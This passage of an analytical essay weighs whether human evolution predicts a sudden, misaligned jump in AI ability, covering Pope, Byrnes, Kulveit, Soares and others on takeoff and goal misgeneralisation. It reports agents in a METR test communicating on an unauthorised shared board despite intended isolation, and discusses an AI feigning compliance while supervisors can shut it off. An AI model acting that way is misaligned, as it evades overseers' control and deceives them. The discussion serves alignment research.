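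Some evidence does support Soares, however. *The Acheulean handaxe* also describes a marked increase in the speed of cultural change after handaxes disappeared, between 300,000 and 200,000 years ago, close to when our species arrived. But this increase was spread over a great many generations, and handaxes are an unusual starting point for the comparison because, according to the same paper, hominins probably did not learn to make them purely from one another.

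### A single mutation for language

Language is the most natural candidate for a single missing skill that, once acquired, made many others possible. Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky have proposed that language depends on an operation called Merge, which combines two units, such as words, into a set that can itself be combined with other units. They think a single mutation produced Merge in one individual. They argue that nobody could have had only part of the operation, and that the available period, about 100,000 years, was too short for several mutations to arise and spread.

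de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, tested the argument about time. They accepted Berwick and Chomsky's assumptions and separated two probabilities: that a mutation with a given advantage occurs at all, and that it then spreads to the whole population.

A mutation with advantage *s*, called its selection coefficient, gives its carriers 1 + *s* times as many offspring as everyone else. In a population of thousands, their formula gives a new mutation a chance of about 1 − e^(−2*s*/(2 + *s*)) of spreading to everyone. They model the advantages of helpful mutations with an exponential distribution that has an average of 1/30, so the share with an advantage of at least *s* is e^(−30*s*). The table applies both formulas.

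| Advantage (*s*) | Share of helpful mutations at least this large | Chance that a mutation of this size spreads to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 in 4 | 1% |
| 10% | 1 in 20 | 9% |
| 20% | 1 in 400 | 17% |
| 50% | 1 in 3.3 million | 33% |
| 100% | 1 in 11 trillion | 49% |

A mutation that doubled the number of offspring would almost never occur, though it would spread about half the time if it did. De Boer and colleagues then simulated populations of 1,500 that accumulated mutations until the total advantage reached 100%. A single mutation was practically never enough, but almost every run included at least one large improvement of between 10% and 40%, so the most likely route had a moderate number of fairly big steps. Several mutations can spread at once, and if one dies out, another with a similar effect will probably arise, so time is not the obstacle that Berwick and Chomsky suppose.

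The figure of 11 trillion is only rough, because the average of 1/30 is a rounded estimate from a small set of experiments on viruses, which can't show how rare an extremely helpful mutation is in humans. De Boer and colleagues also chose a value slightly more favourable to large mutations than their data suggested. More seriously, they assumed that the benefits of separate mutations add up. If four mutations did little until a fifth made them useful together, the genes would have changed gradually while language appeared quite suddenly. The model refutes the claim that evolution had time for only one mutation, but it doesn't rule out a threshold in language itself.

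### Apes, children and puzzle boxes

Experiments on living apes help to identify what is different about humans, though they can't date any of these changes. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tests concerned the physical world, such as finding hidden food, comparing quantities and using tools. The children and the chimpanzees each got about 68% of these right, and the orangutans 59%. Other tests were social, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze. The children got about 74% of these right, and both kinds of ape only about a third.

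The researchers concluded that young children start with a particular gift for learning from others rather than more intelligence of every kind. The children had some advantage because humans ran the social tests, so the apes had to read the behaviour of another species. The children were also very young, and an adult who has spent 20 years using that gift would do far better than any chimpanzee on the physical tests too.

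Lewis Dean and colleagues (2012) tested whether groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and children could build on earlier solutions. In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, they used a three-stage puzzle box, in which each stage depended on the one before and gave a better reward. After 30 hours with the box in each group, only one of 33 chimpanzees had solved the third stage, and four more had reached the second. No capuchin solved the third stage in 53 hours. The children, aged three and four, had only two and a half hours, but in five of their eight groups at least two children solved the third stage. The children taught and copied each other and shared rewards, and those who received more of this help got further.

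Chimpanzees can nevertheless learn some things from others that they don't invent themselves. In *Chimpanzees Use Social Information to Acquire a Skill They Fail to Innovate* (2024), Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia a box that released peanuts. To open it, a chimpanzee had to fetch a ball, hold open a drawer and put the ball inside. None managed it in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups to demonstrate the method, and 14 others learned it. Such learning is one requirement for cumulative culture, but humans designed the skill and trained the demonstrators, and the chimpanzees did not improve it.

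*Complexity and technological evolution* cites an earlier review that judged the evidence for cumulative culture in other animals inconclusive. In *Human Culture Is Uniquely Open-Ended Rather than Uniquely Cumulative* (2024), Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argue that some animal traditions do accumulate changes, and that human culture is special because this accumulation seems to have no limit. If so, a small difference between species could lead to an enormous difference in results. Two populations might improve their skills in much the same way at first, but one would stop after a few steps while the other carried on for hundreds of thousands of years.

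### Population size and the Tasmanian example

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has proposed a mechanism that could stop or start such growth without any change in the brain. He argues that technology depends less on clever individuals than on how many people learn from one another. In the model in his paper *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most end up worse than their model, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and a larger group has more of these lucky few. The average change in skill per generation is

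Δ*z* = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

where *N* is the number of learners, *α* is the skill that a typical copy loses, and *β* measures how much copies vary. Suppose that *α* is 8 and *β* is 1. A group of 1,000 then loses about half a point of skill per generation, while a group of 3,000 gains a little more than half a point. The turning point is at about 1,670 people. A population that slowly grew past that size would see its technology begin to improve, though its members were no cleverer than their grandparents.

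Henrich's main example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. The islanders numbered only a few thousand when Europeans arrived, and they had a much simpler set of tools than people on the mainland. Henrich argues that they had lost bone tools, warm fitted clothing and fishing equipment because too few people remained to preserve the skills.

Critics dispute both the example and the model. The anthropologist Dwight Read has argued that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends more on how risky their food supply is than on the size of their population. People may also give up a tool because they no longer need it. *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (Vaesen et al., 2016) argues that the model works only under implausible conditions and conflicts with evidence from archaeology and from living hunter-gatherers.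 The model depends heavily on the assumption that learners copy the best person in the group. If they copy a parent instead, the ln *N* term disappears from the equation, and population size makes no difference.

The ape and child experiments support Henrich's emphasis on social learning better than the Tasmanian case supports his emphasis on population size. His model still shows that a species' technology can change abruptly without an equally abrupt change in its brain.

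### Airspeed on two clocks

Airspeed is one of Soares's own measures. Insects were flying more than 300 million years ago, and the fastest bird, the peregrine falcon, reaches a little over 300 km/h in a dive. The Wright brothers' aircraft flew at about 50 km/h in 1903. In 1967, the X-15 rocket plane reached about 7,270 km/h.

How sudden the human rise looks depends on the period used for comparison. The table scales each of two histories to a single year, with the present at midnight on 31 December.

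| Event | 300 million years of animal flight | 300,000 years of *Homo sapiens* |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* appears | 31 December, about 3:15 pm | 1 January |
| The Wright brothers fly | 13 seconds before midnight | 31 December, about 8:25 pm |
| The X-15 sets its record | 6 seconds before midnight | 31 December, about 10:15 pm |

On the first clock, our species appears and breaks the record within the same afternoon and evening, which fits Soares's description. On the second, the species exists for more than 99.9% of the year, or about 12,000 generations, before anyone flies an aeroplane. Airspeed rose abruptly, but only after people had developed engines, fuels and workshops, and far too late for the arrival of a new species to be the immediate cause.

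Soares could fairly reply that no other species would ever have built an aircraft, and that 300,000 years is a short time in evolution. He could add that the delay is not very comforting, because anyone who judged humans by how fast they could fly would have seen no sign of danger for almost all of their history, even while humans were learning to make better tools and hunt larger animals. But his account requires the new species to speed things up suddenly, and humans did so only on an evolutionary timescale.

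The trends that accelerate do so at very different times. Brain size begins to increase faster around 700,000 years ago, the most complex stone tools begin to gain complexity faster around 600,000 years ago, and airspeed rises sharply after 1903. The number of neurons in a brain of a given size shows no such change. The clearest candidate for a sudden change near the arrival of *Homo sapiens* is the faster turnover of tools after the handaxe, but this took tens of thousands of years.

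## Whether the human case carries over to AI training

The human record tells us about AI only if training an AI resembles evolution in whatever respects produced the human rise. Soares's comparison has four steps:

1. Natural selection, which is simple and slow, built brains that learn.
2. Those brains then gained abilities much faster than natural selection could have added them.
3. The cause was something general about learners that become good enough, and not a peculiarity of evolution.
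4. Gradient descent is also a simple process that builds learners, so at some point an AI system will gain abilities much faster than gradient descent could add them.

Nobody in this debate denies that human culture has changed faster than human genes. The participants disagree about whether the cause was general or specific to humans, and whether gradient descent is enough like natural selection for the human case to carry over to AI training.

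### Yudkowsky's reading of the hominid record

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, drew a more limited conclusion from the same history, that intelligence did not become exponentially harder to improve. If each gain had taken exponentially more effort than the last, he argued, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the earlier step from *Australopithecus*, a hominin with a smaller brain, to *Homo erectus*. By his rough dates, the later step took 1.8 million years and the earlier one took 3.2 million.

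He admits that the three fossils he names prove little by themselves, so he adds an argument about energy. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with 19%, and extra thinking brought little benefit, natural selection would favour a smaller brain that saved the energy. Human brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, which suggests that better organisation made extra brain tissue more worthwhile.

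He also argues that if improvements became steadily harder, slower species should have nearly caught up with the leader. Millions of species are poisonous, and none has poison good enough to drive out the rest, but only one species builds machines. This argument is weaker than it looks, because having only one such species today doesn't mean the leader never had rivals. Neanderthals were close competitors until about 40,000 years ago.

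Natural selection may also have favoured intelligence more strongly once hominins began to compete mainly by their wits. Yudkowsky accepts this, and it could explain why brains grew faster later. But he denies that the returns on further improvements could still have fallen sharply. A mutation with a small advantage *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of spreading through a population of *N*, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to spread. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance and takes 875 generations. One with a 0.3% advantage has a 0.6% chance and takes almost 9,000 generations, or more than 200,000 years. If each improvement had been worth much less than the one before, the evolution of intelligence would have almost stopped.

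Yudkowsky's argument from human evolution does not require a sudden rise in intelligence. He describes hominid intelligence as growing at a steady or moderately accelerating pace under natural selection. His case for an explosion depends on the further claim that an AI could use its intelligence to redesign itself, and this kind of research feedback has no counterpart in the fossil record. He infers from the record only that intelligence did not become prohibitively hard to improve on the way to the human level. He expects engineers to find the same route no harder, since they can plan ahead. Engineers can design a freely rotating wheel, for example, but natural selection almost never produces one because useful intermediate forms are rare.

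His paper also considers the possibility that humans owe most of their success to crossing a one-time threshold, such as gaining the ability to share knowledge. In that case, an AI with a better brain would not gain the advantage over humans that humans gained over chimpanzees. Yudkowsky doubts that such a young species is already 99% of the way past any such threshold, and thinks 10% or 0.03% more likely. The printing press brought enormous gains long after speech and writing, and AI systems might copy whole skills to one another. But he concedes that going from no accumulation to a little could matter more than all later progress.

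### Christiano's chimpanzee argument

*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's views, quotes his reply to the human case. He argues that a chimpanzee's success in life depends very little on designing tools, doing science or adding to a culture, so natural selection could have failed for millions of years to produce simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at these things. Even among early humans, passing knowledge on helped the group a lot but the individual only a little. When circumstances changed and such skills became advantageous, they could improve very quickly.

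Christiano concludes from this that a process of improvement generally makes steady progress on whatever it selects for, but that other qualities can change abruptly. Developers select AI systems for usefulness, so he expects usefulness to rise much more smoothly than it did in our ancestors.

Yudkowsky answered this in his 2021 discussion with Christiano by pointing out that natural selection did not favour humans for building nuclear plants either. It favoured them for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains were general enough to do nuclear physics, chemistry and metallurgy. Natural selection can add only a limited number of genes in a few million years, so he argued that some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must open up many fields at once. He treats this as a fact about which minds are possible, one that holds whether or not anybody is looking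 for such a mind.

Christiano can accept that fact and still expect developers to approach the change gradually. They will do so only if they notice and pursue its weaker forms. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* splits this condition into two questions. It offers, as very rough estimates, a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that AI developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their systems. If the two questions are independent, Christiano's argument has a 15% chance of succeeding on both.

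Other species may lack advanced culture because culture is of little use until a species can copy skills accurately. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, and the first failure ends the chain of learners, the chain has an average length of 1/(1 − *p*), which is 10 at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. The value of culture could therefore rise abruptly even if accuracy improves steadily. Selecting for culture from the start would not remove this effect, so the effect is a problem for Christiano's argument.

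*Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)...* proposes a thought experiment that separates the two explanations. Somebody breeds monkeys, always choosing those that have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation, until they build one. On Christiano's view, their progress would be much more continuous than ours was. The author leans slightly towards thinking it would be about as uneven as ours. Nobody can run the experiment, and the fossil record does little to settle the question.

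The history of AI shows that developers can overlook important ideas for a long time. As *Continuing the takeoffs debate* points out, the field dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early kind in their book *Perceptrons*. If an idea multiplies the effect of computing power, finding it later makes the jump larger because developers have more computing power by then. Developers may also know what skill they want but have no good way to measure it. They would then train on tasks that are easy to score and hope the skill appears, which is much closer to what natural selection did.

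Christiano's argument is stronger where people can work alongside an AI. People can do what the AI can't, so a system that does only part of a job is still useful, and developers have a reason to improve it. A wild animal gets no such help, so it dies if it lacks several skills it needs, even if it is brilliant at another.

### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepts that humans took a sharp left turn, but argues that it depended on an earlier waste of learning that AI developers don't repeat. In most species, what an animal learns dies with it, and only genetic changes reach the next generation. So although brains improved smoothly, the improvements made little difference for a long time. Humans then began to pass some of their knowledge on through culture, which let learning build up across generations.

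He estimates how much this sped up progress. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds, one person's brain makes roughly 1.2 billion updates for each update natural selection makes to the genes. Even if culture keeps only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it still advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

Even if the share that survives were only one part in 100 million, culture would still be about 12 times as fast as natural selection. Pope also assumes that one brain update gathers at least as much information as one generation of natural selection, which he thinks is probably conservative. The larger problem is that he calculates a potential speed, not an observed one. Early toolmakers passed on their skills for hundreds of thousands of years and hardly improved them, so transmission alone did not produce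 anything close to a 100,000-fold gain.

Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable reserve to release. They put most of their computing power into a single large training run, rather than creating millions of small learners, letting each take billions of steps, and then deleting them all to make one small change to the design. When OpenAI built GPT-4, it predicted some of the model's results from smaller models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Pope doubts that all the tuning for GPT-4 took as much computing power as the final run.

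Developers train each new model from scratch, but even perfect reuse of the old ones would help only a little, because each leading model uses several times more computing power than the one before. If the factor is ten, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the newest one. Culture, by contrast, gave humans access to a resource about a billion times larger than the one evolution had been using.

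His account also changes what counts as the AI equivalent of evolution. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes agrees with him that a training run is more like learning within a lifetime than like evolution.

| In nature | In Soares's comparison | In Pope's and Byrnes's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Developers' search for better designs and settings |
| The genome | The parameters that gradient descent sets | The code that defines the model and its training |
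| Learning within a lifetime | What the finished system learns as it runs | Gradient descent during training |

In AI training, gradient descent is already the fast learning process, and there is no faster one to overtake it the way learning in brains overtook natural selection.

Pope illustrates his point with an imaginary car-maker called EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode. Engineers at other companies worry that scaling up their own prototypes will make them explode too. They then discover that EVO-Inc. belongs to insane space clowns who fit armed landmines as hubcaps. Pope argues that other car-makers can learn practically nothing from this, because they were never going to use landmines. They may still have to stop their fuel tanks from catching fire in a crash, but armour between the driver and the wheels, which would make sense at EVO-Inc., wouldn't help with that.

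In his view, an AI developer who wanted to repeat the human turn by the same mechanism would have to build a learner inside the training process with goals that don't refer to human values, give it about a billion times more optimisation power than the process that shapes it, and let it run without supervision. Researchers have tried training with an inner and an outer loop. One method, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, used 10 to 40 times more computing power in its inner loop than in its outer loop, but later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner-loop computation. Giving the inner loop so much more power therefore looks inefficient as well as dangerous.

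Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible by two other routes. AI systems could do AI research, and progress could speed up sharply around the time they contribute more than humans do. They could also seek out their own training data. For instance, an AI trying to improve at bioengineering might run repeated experiments and learn from the results much faster than human scientists do.

He expects both routes to be less abrupt than the human turn, because neither suddenly releases a learner that is many orders of magnitude faster than everything before it. Researchers can also study both in existing systems. He thinks the gains would be less general, too. He argues that humans became good at many things by gathering knowledge about each over many generations, so an AI should need new data from a field before mastering it.

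### Whether evolution had left so much unused

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, disputes the evolutionary history. Animals already pass on information without genes: parents teach, offspring imitate, mothers send hormonal signals before birth, and beavers leave dams to their young. In two regions of the monkey cortex, about 10% of neurons respond both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another monkey do so. Kulveit takes these neurons to be machinery for large-scale imitation. If animals already had all these ways to pass on knowledge, and passing on more was so valuable, it's strange that they hadn't evolved to do so.

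One reader replied that these channels are much weaker than speech. A beaver's dam shapes the place where its young grow up without teaching them anything, and imitation copies an action without the reason for it. Pope could say instead that other animals don't improve what they inherit, which fits the evidence better. The chimpanzees in Zambia, for example, copied a trained demonstrator but did not improve the method.

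The change does weaken Pope's argument, though, because if the difference lies in improving what one inherits, a wider channel between generations can't be the whole explanation. Someone still has to explain what made improvement possible. Kulveit suggests that culture itself may have been the event. Ideas can spread, vary and compete much as genes do, and once each idea reached more than one new person on average, a second evolutionary search began. If 100 people hold an idea and each generation passes it to 0.9 people per holder, the idea has practically disappeared after 50 generations. At 1.1 people per holder, almost 12,000 people have it by then.

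He illustrates this with an imaginary case in which repeating an exact string of 128 bits let our ancestors cast a spell that raised their reproductive success by 50%. They might have had plenty of capacity to pass the string on long before anyone discovered it. Progress would then look flat until the discovery and very steep afterwards. Pope's arithmetic can't be used to predict this jump because it measures only how much information people can pass on, regardless of its content.

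It is hard to tell which story is right by studying modern humans, because about ten thousand generations of genetic evolution have adapted us to culture since it became important. Kulveit compares this with dogs. Chihuahuas are more loyal and less dangerous than wolves, but it would be wrong to conclude that their ancestors had a hidden reserve of loyalty. Our unusual talent for learning from others could likewise be both a cause and a result of culture.

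Pope concludes that evolution gives us no evidence about AI if we understand why humans took the sharp left turn and that mechanism is absent from AI development. Kulveit denies that we understand why humans took the turn. He also doubts that the mechanism is absent from AI development, since in his view AI systems learn very inefficiently. A user could explain something new to GPT-4, open a new conversation, and find that it had retained nothing. This seems similar to how an animal's learning is lost when it dies.

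### Whether the mechanism could return in another form

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks Pope's conditions for a repetition are too narrow. He argues that an inner learner only has to be better than the process that shapes it at the tasks that matter, not a billion times more powerful, and that it can appear without anyone deliberately building it. He adds that if EVO-Inc. had sold the world's most functional cars despite the landmines, that would be relevant to how far to trust other car-makers.

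Mowshowitz's more important argument concerns Pope's two routes. AI systems that do AI research resemble humans working out how to educate other humans, and AI systems that gather data for their successors resemble humans who write textbooks. Pope credits these human activities with humanity's sharp left turn. Mowshowitz asks why AI systems that match human researchers, work much faster and run as many parallel copies would not speed up progress by orders of magnitude. The change might take a few years as they automate one role after another. That would still be a very sharp turn compared with farming societies, which lasted for millennia, and industrial ones, which have lasted for centuries.

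Pope answers that we should work out what causes what in each case and carry over only the shared causes, rather than judge by resemblance. One shared cause is that more learning steps with a better learner bring more progress. This predicts a huge acceleration in evolution, where about a billion times more learning suddenly became usable, but only a continuation of the existing trend in AI development, where budgets were already growing. He also objects that a fast takeoff alone is not a sharp left turn, which requires a sudden increase in generality and a simultaneous failure of alignment.

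That last point is fair. Mowshowitz's analogy supports rapid progress but doesn't show that abilities in many fields would arrive together. However, the absence of a billion-fold reserve isn't enough to support Pope's case on speed. A hundredfold acceleration would be tiny by the standard of human evolution, but it would fit a century of research into a year.

Another reader suggested treating the whole AI industry as the outer process, in which companies copy whatever scores best on tests and each training run then takes a huge number of steps before anybody examines the result closely. Pope replied that no developer will suddenly get 100,000 to a billion times more computing power than everybody else. The reader objected that a better algorithm, or a system that keeps learning by itself, could make one run qualitatively different without any such increase. Pope agreed that sudden jumps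 from such sources are more likely, but said his argument was only about what evolution shows.

### Generating, selecting and accumulating ideas

Byrnes tries to say what this missing kind of learning would be. He describes science and evolution as progressing by generating new ideas or variations, selecting the good ones, and building on them without any fixed limit. He thinks Pope explains only how humans generate and transmit ideas. Language models also absorb ideas quickly, so on Pope's account they already have what made humans special. But without good selection, a system that produces and shares ideas could fill its culture with nonsense.

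AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, improved at chess by playing against itself, and the rules of the game determined the result of each game without error. In mathematics, a program called a proof assistant can check a formal proof just as reliably. An AI can propose proofs, keep those that pass, train on them and try harder ones. But no program can check a business plan or a military strategy in this way.

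Humans can make progress without such a checker. Byrnes imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics because they can tell which ideas are plausible and fit together, an ability he calls discernment. Pope had similarly argued that a system can teach itself in a field if it is better at recognising good work than at producing it. It produces many attempts, scores them and trains on the best. Pope expects this to stall in most fields as the scores become less accurate measures of quality. Byrnes replies that people's discernment improves as they work, even when nobody gives them the right answers.

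The disagreement affects how fast Pope's second route could be. If new knowledge depends mainly on new data, as Pope thinks, outsiders could follow an AI's progress by counting its experiments and training runs. Byrnes calls this "complete nonsense", because some scientists learn far more than others from each measurement, and published papers contain a good deal of useful data that has been poorly analysed. An AI with excellent discernment could therefore get ahead of human knowledge before its laboratory had done anything remarkable. Byrnes partly accepts that human fields without reliable feedback tend to be a mess, so even human discernment has limits.

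He thinks the change could come from a single training run with a better method, but he would bet on something more gradual, perhaps lasting a couple of years. He also doesn't see it as a one-time threshold. Humans are still generating, selecting and accumulating ideas, and he expects another 100,000 years of this to bring even stranger changes than the last 100,000 did.

### Byrnes's claim and the systems of 2026

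In January 2025, Byrnes wrote that no publicly available model had this combination to any significant degree. Models could judge ideas, but they could keep the results only in the limited text they were working with or through training that people arranged. A person who finds a mistake, by contrast, can permanently correct a belief, and a scientific community can correct its textbooks. Byrnes also wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had independently proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture.

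Mathematics has changed the most since then. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, October 2026). The Next Web reports that they include a claimed proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry (*OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, October 2026). Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, software that checks proofs, and OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. So the model can generate original mathematics, but the most trustworthy results come from the field where Byrnes had already said software could do the selecting.

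Outside that field, selection looks weaker. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. These are only two cases, but they fit the idea that these systems carry out research better than they judge it.

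Agents can now also work on a task for much longer. METR, which tests AI systems, estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete about half of tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. But *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours at OpenAI needed human intervention.

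Better memory appears to improve the same model's performance a lot. The ARC Prize Foundation (September 2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, tested OpenAI's leading model on unfamiliar environments that it had to work out for itself. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around it and 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. This is close to the experiment of supplying a missing skill, though the software may also have helped in other ways.

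Groups of agents can also share what they find. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) describes a test in which developers believed they had isolated about 1,200 OpenAI agents from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. They shared a lot, but within one episode, so this doesn't show that later agents inherited a body of knowledge and improved it.

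Byrnes's claim is therefore out of date for mathematics that software can check, at least if unreleased models count. It holds up better elsewhere. None of these results shows a model permanently correcting what it knows as it works, or building for months on its own judgement in a field without a reliable checker. The combination seems to be arriving in parts, and in some fields before others, which fits his bet on gradual change. But discernment that works in every field could still arrive late and make new abilities possible in many fields at once.

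### What one case can support

Human evolution shows that a fairly simple process can produce minds that master fields which had no part in shaping them, but it doesn't show how easily such minds arise. As Yudkowsky notes, planets where intelligence never evolved have nobody to ask the question, so our existence is a poor guide to the odds.

The human case also offers mechanisms to look for in AI systems. Pope's account suggests checking for a part of a system that updates itself about a billion times more often than the training process around it. Kulveit's inefficiency argument suggests measuring how much of what an AI learns in use reaches later systems, and Byrnes's suggests testing whether an AI gets better at judging ideas without outside answers. Because these are measurements of AI systems, a positive result would be evidence whether or not the same thing had happened to our ancestors.

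Estimating a probability from the human case is harder. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that learners generally tend to take off suddenly, and suppose this tendency would have made a sudden human rise certain. How much the human rise should change that 20% depends on how likely a sudden rise was without the tendency.

| Chance of a sudden human rise without a general tendency | Belief in the tendency after seeing the rise |
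|---|---|
| 5% | 83% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 22% |
| 100% | 20% |

Pope says that Soares's argument requires a probability near zero, but Pope puts it at about 100% because he thinks evolution's waste made the turn inevitable. Christiano similarly says that the prior probability of his own explanation limits how much the human case can teach us about intelligence. Mowshowitz replies that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, everybody would have counted that against a sudden AI takeoff, so its rapid development must count in favour of one. Pope answers that such a gradual history is close to impossible and would contradict almost all his models of how learning works.

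Mowshowitz is right that "no evidence" is too strong for anyone who has doubts about Pope's history, and Kulveit gives good reasons for doubt. But the doubts have to be large to change much. Someone might be 70% confident in Pope's account and think that, if it is wrong, a sudden rise has a 10% chance without a general tendency. Their overall chance of a sudden rise without a general tendency, the figure for the left-hand column, is then 73%. Their belief in a general tendency should rise from 20% to about 26%.

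## Whether goals carry over as abilities grow

A sudden gain in ability would be good news if the AI system still pursued what its developers intended. Soares thinks the system wouldn't, and he relies on human evolution for this claim too. Someone could accept his account of how fast human abilities grew and still reject his account of human goals.

### The argument from contraception

Inclusive genetic fitness is success in passing on one's genes, directly or through relatives. Throughout our ancestry, natural selection favoured genes that raised it, yet hardly anybody wants to maximise it. People want food, sex, company and children because those desires led to surviving descendants in the places where our ancestors lived. Soares gives the example of contraception, which lets people satisfy their desire for sex without having descendants. He concludes that training a mind to achieve something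 doesn't necessarily make the mind want it, and that the difference between what it was trained to achieve and what it wants may show only when it is clever enough to find new options.

Yudkowsky made a similar point about taste in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*. Our taste buds suit a world where people were close to starving and ate foods like apples and roast rabbit, but we still follow them now that chocolate is cheap.

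In a passage that Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky argues that abilities carry over through such a change better than goals, because prediction errors correct false beliefs but nothing similar corrects unwanted goals. Training cannot distinguish between two goals that produce the same behaviour in every training example, even if they would lead to very different behaviour elsewhere.

### Whether humans really failed the test

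Kaj Sotala, one of the critics Byrnes reviews, argues that fitness was never the target of selection and only measures how strongly selection favours a trait. When soot blackened English cities, dark peppered moths became common because birds could not see them as easily. When the air became cleaner, the light ones returned. Selection favoured opposite colours in the two periods, but biologists would say that the fitter moths were spreading in both. Sotala thinks selection similarly gave humans separate desires for sex, children and many other things, and that we still act on all of them. Foragers limited their families long before modern contraception, sometimes by killing newborns. If developers train an AI steadily for one thing, he expects that goal to last at least as well as parental love has.

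Sotala accepts a weaker version of the argument, in which desires stay the same but have different effects in new surroundings. This concedes a good deal to Soares, because a system that pleases its supervisors only because they can switch it off might keep the same desires after they lose that power and then behave very differently. But Sotala argues that evolution gives us no reason to expect the difference to be catastrophic.

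In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell judges evolution by how many copies of a species' genes exist. He gives humans a score of more than 10,000, compared with 1 for a typical species of great ape. With about 8 billion people alive, that is correct for any ape species with a population of up to 800,000. He adds that if intelligence commonly destroyed a species' interest in reproducing, archaeologists should have found the ruins of other intelligent species that died out. The lack of ruins is weak evidence, however, because no other species seems to have become intelligent enough to leave any.

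One reader objected that natural selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, whatever happens to the total. In a stable population, for example, a new gene might give its carriers 10% more surviving children than everybody else, but reduce everybody's number of children by 20% once all of them carry it. The gene would take over, and the population would then shrink by 12% per generation, since 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. If the standard is relative share, the billions of people alive don't show that humans turned out as selection favoured. Cannell replied that humans wouldn't be a failure by any reasonable standard.

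Katja Grace uses a broader standard in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024). She argues that selection favours whatever continues to exist, and that humans may do astonishingly well at this if they spread to other galaxies, though she also sees a large chance that they destroy themselves first. A commenter replied that surviving and colonising the galaxy would help with almost any goal, so it isn't surprising that humans want to. The same would be true of an AI, so its survival would not be evidence that it had kept the goals its developers gave it.

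Birth rates might still recover. Another reader of Cannell's post put the world's rate at 2.3 children per woman, just above the 2.1 needed for a stable population, and expected groups with more children to replace those with fewer. This could happen quickly. If 1% of a population has four children per woman and all their descendants do the same, while everyone else has 1.4, that 1% becomes about two thirds of the population in five generations. But this correction is possible only because selection never stops acting on us. Developers can correct an AI only while they can retrain it, and in Soares's scenario they no longer can.

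### Soares's answer to the critics

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares separates two claims that he thinks people confuse. The modest one is that humans don't literally try to maximise their genetic fitness. He asks whether you would let someone replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that led you more efficiently to safe places with plenty of food, and whether you would agree to die so that something made from your atoms could spread your genes as widely as possible. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept both offers.

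The stronger claim is that if an AI valued goodness only in the way humans value genetic fitness, the future would not be particularly good. Loving our children looks close to caring about our genes, but most parents would go on loving a child who somehow moved to a body without DNA. Technology could therefore let parents keep the children they love without preserving their genes. Soares expects an AI to find similar ways, which he calls "goodness-condoms", of satisfying its own goals without the parts that matter to us.

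I think he establishes the modest claim, and neither Cannell nor Grace really disputes it. The stronger claim depends on his remark that the best options usually lie at extremes, where similar goals differ most. Choosing an extreme option isn't always disastrous. If an AI picks the best of a million options by a measure that has a correlation of 0.9 with what we want, and both are normally distributed, its choice will still be about 4.4 standard deviations above average in what we want. Disaster requires the correlation to break down among options that weren't available during training, as the link between sweetness and good nutrition did when people invented sweets.

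Soares also considers the reply that an AI might learn honesty and fairness because it has to live among others, as humans did. He calls this wishful thinking and leaves the argument for another occasion.

### A designer who comes back after 100,000 years

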